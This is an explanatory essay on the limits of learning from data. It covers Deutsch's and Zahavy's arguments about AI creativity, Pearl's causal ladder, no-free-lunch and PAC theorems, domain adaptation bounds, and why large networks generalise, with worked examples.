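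A follower of Deutsch could answer that people chose the score, and that a score is a poor substitute for criticism. This is a reasonable complaint about AlphaEvolve, but extending it to all possible machines requires an argument. The hard-to-vary criterion doesn't provide one, because a program could also check whether a theory survives changes to its details. The program would need a way to decide which changes are small, and that depends on the language used to state the theory, just as simplicity does. Velthoven and Marcus quote Deutsch's remark that building general intelligence without understanding how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough, but evolution produced creative people without understanding anything.

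### What would change Deutsch's mind

Deutsch told the investor Naval in *The Deutsch Files I* that using ChatGPT many times a day had not fundamentally changed this view of AI. Deutsch doesn't claim to have proved that language models can't become general intelligences. In *The Deutsch Files III*, he says that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a theory of it.

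In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described to Deutsch a future model, "GPT-8", that had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him as saying that the model could also tell the story of how it did it, what problems it had been thinking about, and why it decided to work on that one. Altman asked whether this would make the model an AGI, and Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

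Deutsch gives more weight to the story of how a solution was found than to the solution itself. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that science consists of seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and criticising and testing them. By this standard, a correct theory of quantum gravity would not be enough if it came out of a search somebody else had set up. The standard is hard to apply because language models have been trained on many scientists' accounts of their discoveries, and could write a convincing one about work they had done in some other way. To check such an account, one would have to compare it with a record of the work.

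### Zahavy's argument from abduction

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, replaces the general notion of a good explanation with a particular type of inference.

1. New theories come from abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis that would explain a surprising observation.
2. Language models do induction and deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.
3. Neither induction nor deduction could have led to general relativity. Newton's theory had almost no error left to fit, and Einstein's axioms did not follow from anything already known.
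4. Therefore a language model that knew what Einstein knew could not have invented general relativity.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came up with this classification and explained it with a bag of beans. Someone who knows that all the beans in the bag are white, and that a handful came from it, can deduce that the handful is white. Someone who draws several white handfuls from the bag may infer by induction that all its beans are white. Someone who finds white beans on the table next to a bag of white beans may guess, by abduction, that they came from the bag. Zahavy adds that abduction can lead to a new rule, as it did for Einstein.

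Before 1915, experiments had shown that inertial mass (resistance to acceleration) equals gravitational mass to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun in that time, so the discrepancy is one part in 12.5 million. A loss that squared this fraction would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Zahavy concludes that prediction error would have given a program driven by it no grounds for rebuilding physics, and that the program might have kept Newton's theory and added an extra planet instead.

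Whether the error counts as small depends on the units. Physicists usually divide an error by the measurement uncertainty before squaring it. If the uncertainty was 3 arcseconds, the squared error for Mercury is about 205, compared with about 1 from noise alone. A loss calculated this way would have shown that something was wrong, but would not have identified the cause.

The extra planet is a bad example of a failure to abduce. Astronomers did propose one, which they called Vulcan. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers then found Neptune where he had calculated it would be. Astronomers proposed both planets to explain surprising observations, which is abduction. A machine that proposed Vulcan would therefore have abduced, but wrongly, as the best astronomers of the time did.

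Einstein was also motivated by a conflict between theories, not by a misfit with data. In Newton's theory gravity acts at a distance, whereas physicists had come to describe electricity and magnetism by fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI looking for inconsistencies in the scientific literature could have found this conflict, much as programs find bugs in code, and thinks it plausible that a current model could derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. The model might even have avoided a mistake that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made in 1913, which took two years to correct. They rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed that these did not reduce to Newton's law in weak fields.

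Zahavy argues that the remaining step, choosing the axioms, required a simulated bodily experience, which a model trained on text cannot have. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Zahavy describes the related case of a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Objects released in the box all reach the floor together, whatever they are made of, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity were locally the same thing. In Zahavy's view, the simulated experience let him discard most possible axioms without trying them. In effect, it gave him a good inductive bias. One could test directly whether a trained model's bias could rule out axioms in the same way, using a model trained only on texts from before relativity.

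Zahavy makes two concessions that narrow the argument. One concerns the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver sees two to five pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. Zahavy says these puzzles require an abductive leap because they provide too few examples for statistical induction. A model that solves new puzzles of this kind therefore makes such leaps and lacks only the physical simulation.

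The other is the proposed remedy, which is to combine language models with interactive world models such as Google DeepMind's Genie, in which an agent can act on a simulated scene and see what happens. But Genie is itself a neural network fitted to video. If something like Genie could supply what Einstein had, then the limitation comes from training on text alone, not from curve-fitting. Zahavy also restricts the proposal to the physical sciences, where a simulation would model the material world, so the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 don't count directly against it.

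### Pearl's ladder of causation

Pearl's argument doesn't depend on how scientists think. It concerns what a given kind of data can determine.

1. Causal questions are about what would happen if somebody acted, or what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.
2. Observations alone don't determine the answers to such questions.
3. Deep learning fits functions to observations.
4. Therefore deep learning can't answer causal questions.

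Pearl arranges questions on a "ladder" with three rungs, which he explained to Peterman in *Turing Award Winner* using examples about smoking. The lowest rung, association, is for questions that can be answered by observing people, such as how long heavy smokers live. The middle rung, intervention, is for questions such as how long a person would live if made to smoke five packs a day. The top rung is for counterfactuals, such as whether an alert 80-year-old who has always smoked five packs a day would be as alert without having smoked. This differs from a question about intervention because the outcome is already known and is evidence about that person's constitution.

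The lowest rung deals with P(y|x), the probability of y among cases where x occurs. The middle rung deals with P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when somebody brings x about. These can be very different. Rain is more probable when a barometer reads low, but moving the needle won't bring on rain. Pearl points out that ordinary equations don't express this distinction, since an equation relating air pressure to the needle can be solved for either one.

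### Two coins

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues (2022), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the rungs are separate. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that for almost every causal model, there is another that gives the same probabilities for everything one could observe but a different answer to some question about interventions. For almost every model, there is also another that matches it on every observation and intervention but differs on some counterfactual. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has probability zero of being one.

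In model A, coin X is fair, and a mechanism sets coin Y to match it. In model B, a hidden fair coin sets both X and Y, and neither affects the other. Under either model, an observer sees two heads half the time and two tails half the time. Any sequence of observations, however long, is therefore equally probable under A and B.

Now suppose an experimenter forces X to be 1. In model A, Y becomes 1 with probability 1. In model B, the hidden coin still decides Y, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5. The observations did not show this difference, but a short experiment can. If the experimenter forces X to 1 ten times and Y is 1 every time, model B had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that result.

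A network trained on the observations would learn to predict Y from X and would score 100% on an i.i.d. test, whichever model was true. If people then began to set X by hand, the network would still be right every time in A but only half the time in B. The change in B is a concept shift, because P(y|x) falls from 1 to 0.5. Nobody could have predicted it from the network's errors on the training data, because there were none.

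Counterfactuals require a different pair of models. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each patient receives a drug. In model C the drug does nothing, and half of all patients recover anyway. In model D half of the patients recover only if they get the drug, and the other half only if they don't. Both models give a 50% recovery rate with the drug and without it, so no trial, however large, can distinguish them. But a patient who received the drug and recovered would still have recovered without it in model C, and would not have in model D.

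The theorem assumes nothing about neural networks, so a statistician or an infant who could only watch the coins would be just as unable to tell A from B. It also allows causal conclusions from observations combined with additional knowledge. Someone who knows that there is no hidden coin, and that Y can't influence X, can infer model A without any experiment. Pearl's rule is that answering a question on one rung requires assumptions from that rung or a higher one. The argument therefore depends on its third premise, that deep learning has only observations to work with.

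### Text that records experiments

Language models learn from text, and people write about what they have done. In a world like model A, people would report that whenever they turned the first coin to heads, the second showed heads too. In a world like model B, the second coin would show tails in half of those reports. The two worlds would therefore produce different texts, and the theorem does not rule out a learner that tells the worlds apart by reading.

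Pearl came to the same conclusion in 2023. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie had placed machine learning on the lowest rung. When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked whether this had changed, Pearl said it had, because the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", which may contain information from the higher rungs. Pearl had tried ChatGPT on an example from the book, in which a captain signals to two riflemen, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. After some digressions and further prompting, the chatbot correctly answered that the second rifleman's shot would have been enough to kill him. Pearl graded the answer A+.

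Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and expected that one would have to start again from scratch with a problem of the same structure on another topic, such as inoculations. This prediction was about a 2023 chatbot, but one can test it on any later model. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Making Sense, January 2026), Pearl said that scaling up could not overcome certain mathematical limitations, and that language models summarise world models written by people instead of discovering them from data. Pearl told Peterman that the models' causal answers are compatible with the ladder because their input consists of data that physicians and other authors have already interpreted.

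*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) cites Pearl's views to support the claim that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, but it does not reflect his revised position. Pearl said in 2023 that one can learn a lot of causal information from books.

In *Causal Parrots*, Matej Zečević and colleagues (2023) argue that language models can answer causal questions correctly without reasoning causally. In their view, a model that answers correctly has picked up correlations among statements of causal facts. It can say that altitude affects temperature because that claim appears in its training text, though it has never had measurements of either.

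That may accurately describe many answers. But most people also believe that smoking causes cancer because they have heard or read it, and few could reconstruct the evidence. If learning from testimony disqualifies a model, the same is true of them. The objection is more convincing for new cases, where no text gives the answer and the model has to work it out. To test this, Pearl would give a system raw records of patients, smoking and cancer, let it choose experiments, and withhold the articles in which people have already interpreted such data. He believes current language models would fail.

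### Agents that act

A system that acts can gather interventional data. Pearl agreed with Mackenzie that reinforcement learning trains machines on interventions, but placed it at "level one and three-fourths". He argued that a program that has learned the value of two chess moves can infer nothing about a third it has never tried, or about the effect of combining two actions. This underestimates programs that learn how their environment responds. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned to predict the consequences of moves well enough to plan without a built-in simulator of the game, and it played strong chess in positions it had never seen.

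A learner might even learn to experiment by watching others. A commenter on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum discussion of the 2023 interview, suggested that ChatGPT picks up both knowledge and decision-making by imitating people who can run trials. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained agents only to imitate records of an expert that first experimented to find out which variables affected which and then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. Language models did something similar when prompted with a few examples of experimentation, accompanied by explanations.

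The result doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem. For the two coins, the corresponding strategy would be to force X to 1 several times and look at Y, which would supply the missing data. The agents learned passively how to discover causal facts, and this is a serious difficulty for the view that a system fitted to fixed data can only repeat the causal facts in them.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that makes nearly optimal decisions across a large range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Each shift in their theorem is an intervention on the environment, and the approximation becomes exact as the agent's decisions become optimal.

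The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can buy a ticket that pays 1 if Y is 1, and it knows that somebody has forced X to 1. A good decision-maker will pay up to 1 in model A but only up to 0.5 in model B, so the highest price it will pay reveals which model it is using. Enough bets of this kind, under enough interventions, can reveal the whole causal structure.

Richens and colleagues later proved a related result in *General agents need world models* (2025), for agents that can pursue many different goals over several steps. Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent can choose between two goals for 100 tries, having the door open at most k times or having it open more than k times. As k increases, a capable agent will switch from the second goal to the first when k is about 70, so one can estimate the probability from its choices. The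 estimates improve as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals. One can't extract a model in this way from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

Neither theorem shows that any existing network meets these conditions, or that training on text would produce one that does. The theorems do imply that if a system's decisions stay good across enough interventions, it has a causal model in the sense that matters for prediction, however it was made. This rules out the view, which critics sometimes hold, that a system might handle every intervention we try on it and still have no causal model because it is only a fitted curve. Combined with the hierarchy theorem, they also imply that an agent can't become robust in this way from observations without causal assumptions or records of interventions.

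*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles a small version of Pearl's test. It uses a variant of the "blicket detector", a device that responds when the right objects are on it. Any one of the causal objects is enough under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires several together. Adults and language models chose their own tests and then had to identify the causal objects. Some of the best models came close to human accuracy, though they often explored less efficiently, and conjunctive rules were harder for both people and models. The models could not have learned from text which objects made the device respond, but they may well have learned from people to test objects singly and in combination, since that idea is common in books.

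## What theorems say about learning without assumptions

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what can be learned from observations about the effects of actions. The "no-free-lunch" theorems concern the simpler task of predicting the next case from earlier ones. They show that examples alone never give a reason to prefer one prediction over another. Other theorems guarantee that learning will succeed, but each assumes something that rules out most of the possibilities.

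### Counting the rules that fit

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple version by counting. An unknown rule f takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

Any such rule can be written as a table with 19 rows. The data fill three rows, and each of the other 16 can hold any of 19 numbers, so 19¹⁶ tables fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. Setting f(0) to 7 leaves 15 rows free, so 19¹⁵ of these tables, about 15 quintillion, have that value. The count is the same for every other value, so whatever the learner predicts for f(0) is right in exactly one nineteenth of the tables that fit. This holds for every method of prediction, because the learner receives the same three examples whichever of these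 tables is the true one. In general, with n inputs, k outputs and m examples, k^(n−m) tables fit, and each possible answer at an unseen input appears in k^(n−m−1) of them.

Nearly everyone would guess that f(x) = x. But a statistician with no preference among the tables would give each the same probability, and after seeing the data would still give each possible answer at 0 a probability of 1/19. Held-out test cases don't help. The statistician could pick tables at random until one passed a test on five more inputs, but the tables that pass would still be split evenly among the possible values at each of the remaining 11 inputs.

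The usual advice is to choose from a small set of rules, since a large set will contain some that fit by luck. In arithmetic modulo 19 (keeping only the remainder after division by 19), there are 130,321 polynomials with powers up to x³, but only 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀. This seems to favour f(x) = x, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that there are also only 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, one of which fits all three examples and predicts that f(0) = 9. Both sets score the same on standard measures of complexity, because adding a fixed function to every rule in a set leaves these measures unchanged. We can use the measures to judge how large a set is suitable for a given amount of data, but not which set to use. Preferring low powers of x isn't a general answer either, because some rules that are easy to describe, such as the one that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10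 for the rest, are fitted badly by low-degree polynomials.

### Learning how to learn

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies even if simple rules have worked before. Suppose the learner has already met 100 problems of this kind, found out the whole table each time, and seen that a simple rule was always correct. If we number the 19¹⁹ possible tables (about 2 septillion), the learner's history becomes a set of examples of another function, which takes a problem's place in the sequence and returns the number of its table. The learner has to predict this function's value at 101. Of all the sequences that agree with the first 100 problems, equally many continue with each of the 19¹⁹ tables.

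So the past success of an inductive bias can't by itself be a reason to trust the bias, which is Hume's circle again.

It may seem that evolution got around this, since it produced good learners from ancestors that knew nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues test the idea on an imaginary, infinitely large population of creatures, each born with one of the tables. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures whose table gives the right answer survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three. If every table was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will get through the fourth day, just as if there had been no selection at all. More will get through if the true rule is simple and creatures with simple tables were more common from the beginning. Ebtekar and colleagues think that life on Earth started with an advantage of this kind, because molecules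 form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones. In that case evolution refined an inductive bias that chemistry had supplied. (Their own answer to the problem is an idealised learner that favours short programs, known as Solomonoff induction.)

### What the average assumes

David Wolpert, who published the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. For example, he held that cross-validation, which engineers use to choose the learning method with the fewest errors on held-out data, has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one with the most. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, accept the theorems but reject his conclusion.

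In their simplest example, someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, so there are eight possible histories. Every method of prediction, even always expecting the opposite of what happened before, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. All methods therefore do equally well on average if the eight histories have equal weight. But equal weighting amounts to treating each morning's oatmeal as the toss of a fair coin, which nobody can learn to predict. Likewise, every algorithm is equally good when averaged over all possible rules because that average describes a world where learning is impossible.

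Wolpert defended the uniform average by arguing that anyone who prefers other weights has to justify them, and that as many weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second argument treats all the weightings equally, which repeats the disputed assumption one level up. They think the burden is on Wolpert to justify the uniform average, and they see little reason to suppose that possible worlds have probabilities at all. This seems right, since the count of tables shows that the data don't exclude any answer at 0, but not that all the answers are equally likely.

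A weaker result doesn't depend on the average. Any method that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another method does well, so no such method is universal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms aren't methods of this kind, because they take two inputs. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, takes the data and a set of candidate rules (called a model or hypothesis class) and returns the candidate with the fewest errors on the data. One can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of whatever candidates it receives.

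It provably does. If there are |F| candidates, and n examples drawn independently from one distribution, the error rate of the rule it returns will on average exceed that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln|F| / 2n).

For a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. The opposite algorithm, which returns the candidate with the most errors, gets equally close to the *worst* candidate. Given a set of candidates, we therefore have a good reason to prefer the algorithm that returns the one with the fewest errors. A similar theorem gives a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite.

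The reply leaves open why anyone should trust the set of candidates. An engineer who supplies the 361 rules that begin with x³ − 4x² will get the best of those rules, which predicts that f(0) = 9. Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that justifying the choice of a set leads to the same regress as justifying Norton's local facts, and that this regress soon goes beyond machine learning to the general problem of induction. They also grant that deep learning is a difficult case, because the algorithm is hard to separate from the candidates. No engineer has written down which rules a large network is more likely to learn, so there is no explicit list to defend.

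### A guarantee for a limited set of rules

Once something has limited the candidates, a modest amount of data can go a long way. The standard result comes from the theory of learning that Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. Suppose that the true rule is one of |H| candidates, and that the learner returns a candidate that fits all m examples exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases will be at most ε, provided that

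m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The proof starts with a candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. Such a candidate gets a randomly drawn example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is less than |H|e^(−εm). This is at most δ when m is as large as the formula requires.

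For example, suppose there are 2²⁰ candidate rules, about a million, and we accept a 5% error rate and a 1% chance of failure. The formula gives (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 370 examples. A rule that errs on 5% of cases has roughly a 1 in 175 million chance of fitting all of them, so even among a million such rules, probably none will. With 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion, 647 examples are enough, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

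The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it depends on limiting the candidates. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 2⁷⁸⁴ ways to sort them into cats and non-cats. If all of these ways are candidates, the formula requires more examples than there are pictures.

The formula also shows why picking tables at random until one passes a test is useless. Finding a table that passes a test on t inputs takes about 19^t attempts. The logarithm of 19^t is about 2.9t, so with t examples the formula guarantees only an error rate below 290%, which rules nothing out. A test is strong evidence for a rule chosen in advance, or for the best of a moderate number of rules, but it is no evidence for a rule found by trying enough of them.

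Both conditions of the theorem matter. If the true rule isn't among the candidates, none may fit the examples exactly, and then only the weaker bound for empirical risk minimisation applies. The i.i.d. assumption is needed because the proof uses the same distribution for the 370 examples and the new cases. A rule with a 5% error rate on that distribution will be wrong every time if the new cases all come from the part it gets wrong.

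### When the distribution changes

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for rules that people use on a new distribution. Write S for the training distribution and T for the new one. For any rule h in the set of candidates, where each rule answers yes or no,

(error of h on T) ≤ (error of h on S) + D + λ.

The divergence D measures how different the two distributions are with respect to these candidates. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of candidates, between how often the two disagree with each other on cases from S and how often they disagree on cases from T. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint rule, which is the smallest sum of error rates on S and T that any single candidate achieves.

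The bound follows from comparing h with the best joint rule, h*. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on T is at most D higher than on S, and on S they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on T is therefore at most the sum of its error on S, the errors of h* on S and T, and D.

Suppose a tumour detector errs on 5% of slides at its own hospital, D for a second hospital is 8 percentage points, and a single rule would err on 1% of the old slides and 2% of the new ones. The detector will then err on at most 5 + 8 + (1 + 2) = 16% of slides at the second hospital.

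Engineers can estimate D without knowing any right answers at the new hospital. They train a classifier to tell which hospital a slide came from, and the worse it does, the more alike the two distributions are. Ben-David and colleagues tried a simplified version of this with classifiers that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. They trained the classifiers on reviews of other products and tested them on reviews of clothes. Classifiers trained on products more distant from clothes did worse, as the theory suggests. For books and DVDs, though, the estimated distance alone was well above 50%, so the bound did not guarantee better accuracy than random guessing.

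The last term, λ, is harder to estimate because it depends on right answers from the new distribution. Ben-David and colleagues treated it as negligible for the reviews, since words of praise are much the same for all products. They acknowledged that estimating λ properly would take labelled examples from T, and that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt an old classifier.

Unlabelled data can't replace these examples. Suppose half the slides at each of two hospitals show tumours, but the stain darkens tumours at the first hospital and healthy tissue at the second. Both hospitals then have equal numbers of dark and pale slides, so D is zero. A detector that has learned "dark means tumour" makes no errors at the first hospital and is wrong about every slide at the second. The bound still holds because λ is 1. A third hospital that used the first one's stain would have supplied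 the same unlabelled slides as the second, but the detector would always be right there.

The difference between the first two hospitals is a concept shift. Researchers often assume that only the mix of inputs differs, which they call covariate shift. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption doesn't guarantee success, even if one also assumes either that the two input distributions are similar or that a single rule works well on both.

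Two small cases show why. In the first, training on the 19-row table covers only the inputs 4, 8 and 11, and the new case is 0. Every input keeps its label and the true table is a perfect joint rule, but the examples don't determine f(0). In the second, the inputs are the whole numbers up to a million, and each candidate rule answers "yes" above some threshold. The training examples are all even numbers, whose correct label is "yes", and the new cases are all odd numbers, whose correct label is "no". No number changes its label, and D is almost zero because thresholds can hardly separate even numbers from odd ones. Yet the rule "always yes" fits every training example and gets every new case wrong.

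Common remedies have the same weakness. One is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another with identical training inputs. Another remedy is to train a network to represent old and new cases so that the two groups look alike. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the groups look alike and the network makes few errors on the old data, but it still fails on the new data. Without labels, a network can match one hospital's tumours to the other's healthy tissue.

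Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but it may still take many examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assumed that the training and new distributions are closely related and that a small set of candidates contains the right rule for the new one. The number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, whereas in the i.i.d. case it would depend only on the set of candidates. But they also found settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution, which are usually easy to collect.

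These are all worst-case results. A detector may well work at the next hospital, and many do. But the theorems show that nobody can be sure of this from old labels and new unlabelled slides alone. Being sure also requires knowing something about stains or checking some of the new slides. The number to check needn't be enormous. In an example that Ben-David and colleagues matched roughly to their review data, once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the new distribution, the error bound is lowest if the old data is discarded completely.

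### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

The guarantees above cover how many examples a learner needs, but not how much computing time. A learner may have enough data to single out the right rule and still need longer than the age of the universe to find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that attempts to create human-like intelligence by learning from data face this kind of obstacle.

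One theorem concerns an imagined engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal resources and can sample as many pairs of situations and human responses as needed. The task is to find a program, within a fixed length limit, whose responses are appropriate noticeably more often than chance. According to the theorem, no efficient method can do even this.

The proof links the task to a problem about strings of bits. Someone receives sample strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide whether a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, one could run it on the samples and see whether the resulting program beat chance. But this problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient solution would also give efficient solutions to thousands of other problems that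 computer scientists believe have none. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia has no such method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the argument changes the task. Ingenia needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on *any* distribution a computer can sample efficiently, including labels produced by a cryptographic function designed to look random. Nobody expects a learner to manage that, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure; for example, almost all the moves in a record of people's chess games are legal.

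The proof doesn't depend on any fact about people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with any other learning task. Guerzhoy substitutes the task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The same reasoning would show that this task is intractable, although it is clearly easy. A particular distribution isn't necessarily hard to learn because the general problem is hard, just as not every sudoku is infeasible because very large ones can be.

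A defender might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms whose results are infeasible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. Including the written steps in the training data may make the learner's task much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key of a cipher, the learner is certain to fail, but for an uninteresting reason. A repaired proof would probably also have to address inductive bias, since a learner whose bias suits human behaviour could succeed where a blind search would take too long. Convolutional networks, whose structure suits natural images, learned to classify photographs this way.

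Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that human-like intelligence is learnable from data, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Proving that it is or isn't learnable would require an exact mathematical description of how people behave, which nobody has.

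## Why very large models can fit everything and still generalise

Guarantees about learning from examples are strongest when the learner chooses from a short list of candidate rules, and a large neural network has an enormous list. Freeborn begins with the mathematician John von Neumann's reported remark that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth. The point is that someone with enough parameters, or adjustable numbers, can match any data, so a close match doesn't show that they have found a real pattern. Critics infer from this that a model with billions of parameters can only memorise.

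### Counting parameters

The remark is right that if a set of rules can fit any labels, finding a rule that fits gives no evidence about new cases. Learning theorists call this flexibility the set's capacity. One standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, mention the curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter. Suppose a rule answers "yes" when sin(αx) is positive and "no" otherwise, and the inputs are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. If α = π, the answer is "yes" for all three. Adding 10π to α changes only the first answer, adding 100π changes only the second, and adding 1,000π changes only the third. Some value of α therefore fits any combination of labels for these inputs. The same method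 works if the list is extended to any length, so this one-parameter family has infinite VC dimension.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether image networks could memorise their training data. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They trained each network once on the real labels and once on random labels, which it could fit only by memorising them. Here are the results without regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely).

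| Network | Parameters (millions) | Test accuracy after training on real labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.7 | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.2 | 50.51% | 10.61% |

Every network got at least 99.3% of its training pictures right, whether the labels were correct or random. After training on random labels, the networks scored about 10% on new pictures, the same as guessing. Fitting random labels took only slightly longer and required no changes to the training settings. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

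The critics are therefore right that networks of this size can memorise, and that they do so when there is nothing else to learn. But the same network, trained by the same procedure on real labels, classified 86% of new pictures correctly. Regularisation doesn't explain this, since it raised Inception's score only to about 89%. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test accuracy declined gradually as the share of random labels grew, so the networks were learning the pattern while also memorising the noise.

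The table also shows how much depends on inductive bias. All four networks fitted the same real labels perfectly, so they can't be distinguished by their training scores, yet their accuracy on new pictures ranges from 51% to 86%. Their accuracy ranking doesn't follow the number of parameters either.

Standard theorems can't explain the successes of very large models. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 pictures with ten classes. For a set of rules that can produce all of them, the formula for finite sets guarantees only an error rate below 230%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. The models' successes don't contradict the theorems, though. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a set of rules needs low capacity to have a guarantee covering every possible distribution, but a set without that guarantee may still do well on particular distributions.

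### Double descent

Statistics textbooks taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because very small models miss real patterns and very large ones fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that test error often peaks at around the size where the model can just fit its training data exactly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent. Wilson traces the observation back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, so it predates modern deep learning.

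Linear models show how extra parameters can help. Suppose the only training example has features 3 and 4 and the correct answer 25, and the model predicts 3w₁ + 4w₂. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit exactly. If gradient descent starts at (0, 0), each step changes the weights by a multiple of (3, 4), so the only exact fit it can reach is w₁ = 3, w₂ = 4. This is also the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, 25, compared with about 39 for (0, 6.25). Training therefore favours small weights here, even though the training objective doesn't reward them.

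Suppose that each feature is a noisy measurement of the quantity to be predicted. With as many features as examples, there is usually just one exact fit, and it often needs large positive and negative weights tuned to the measurement errors in those examples. With many more features, gradient descent can spread small weights over all of them, and the errors largely cancel out, as they do in an average. Both models fit the training data exactly, but the larger one has many exact fits, and gradient descent finds one that predicts new examples better.

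### A soft preference for simple rules

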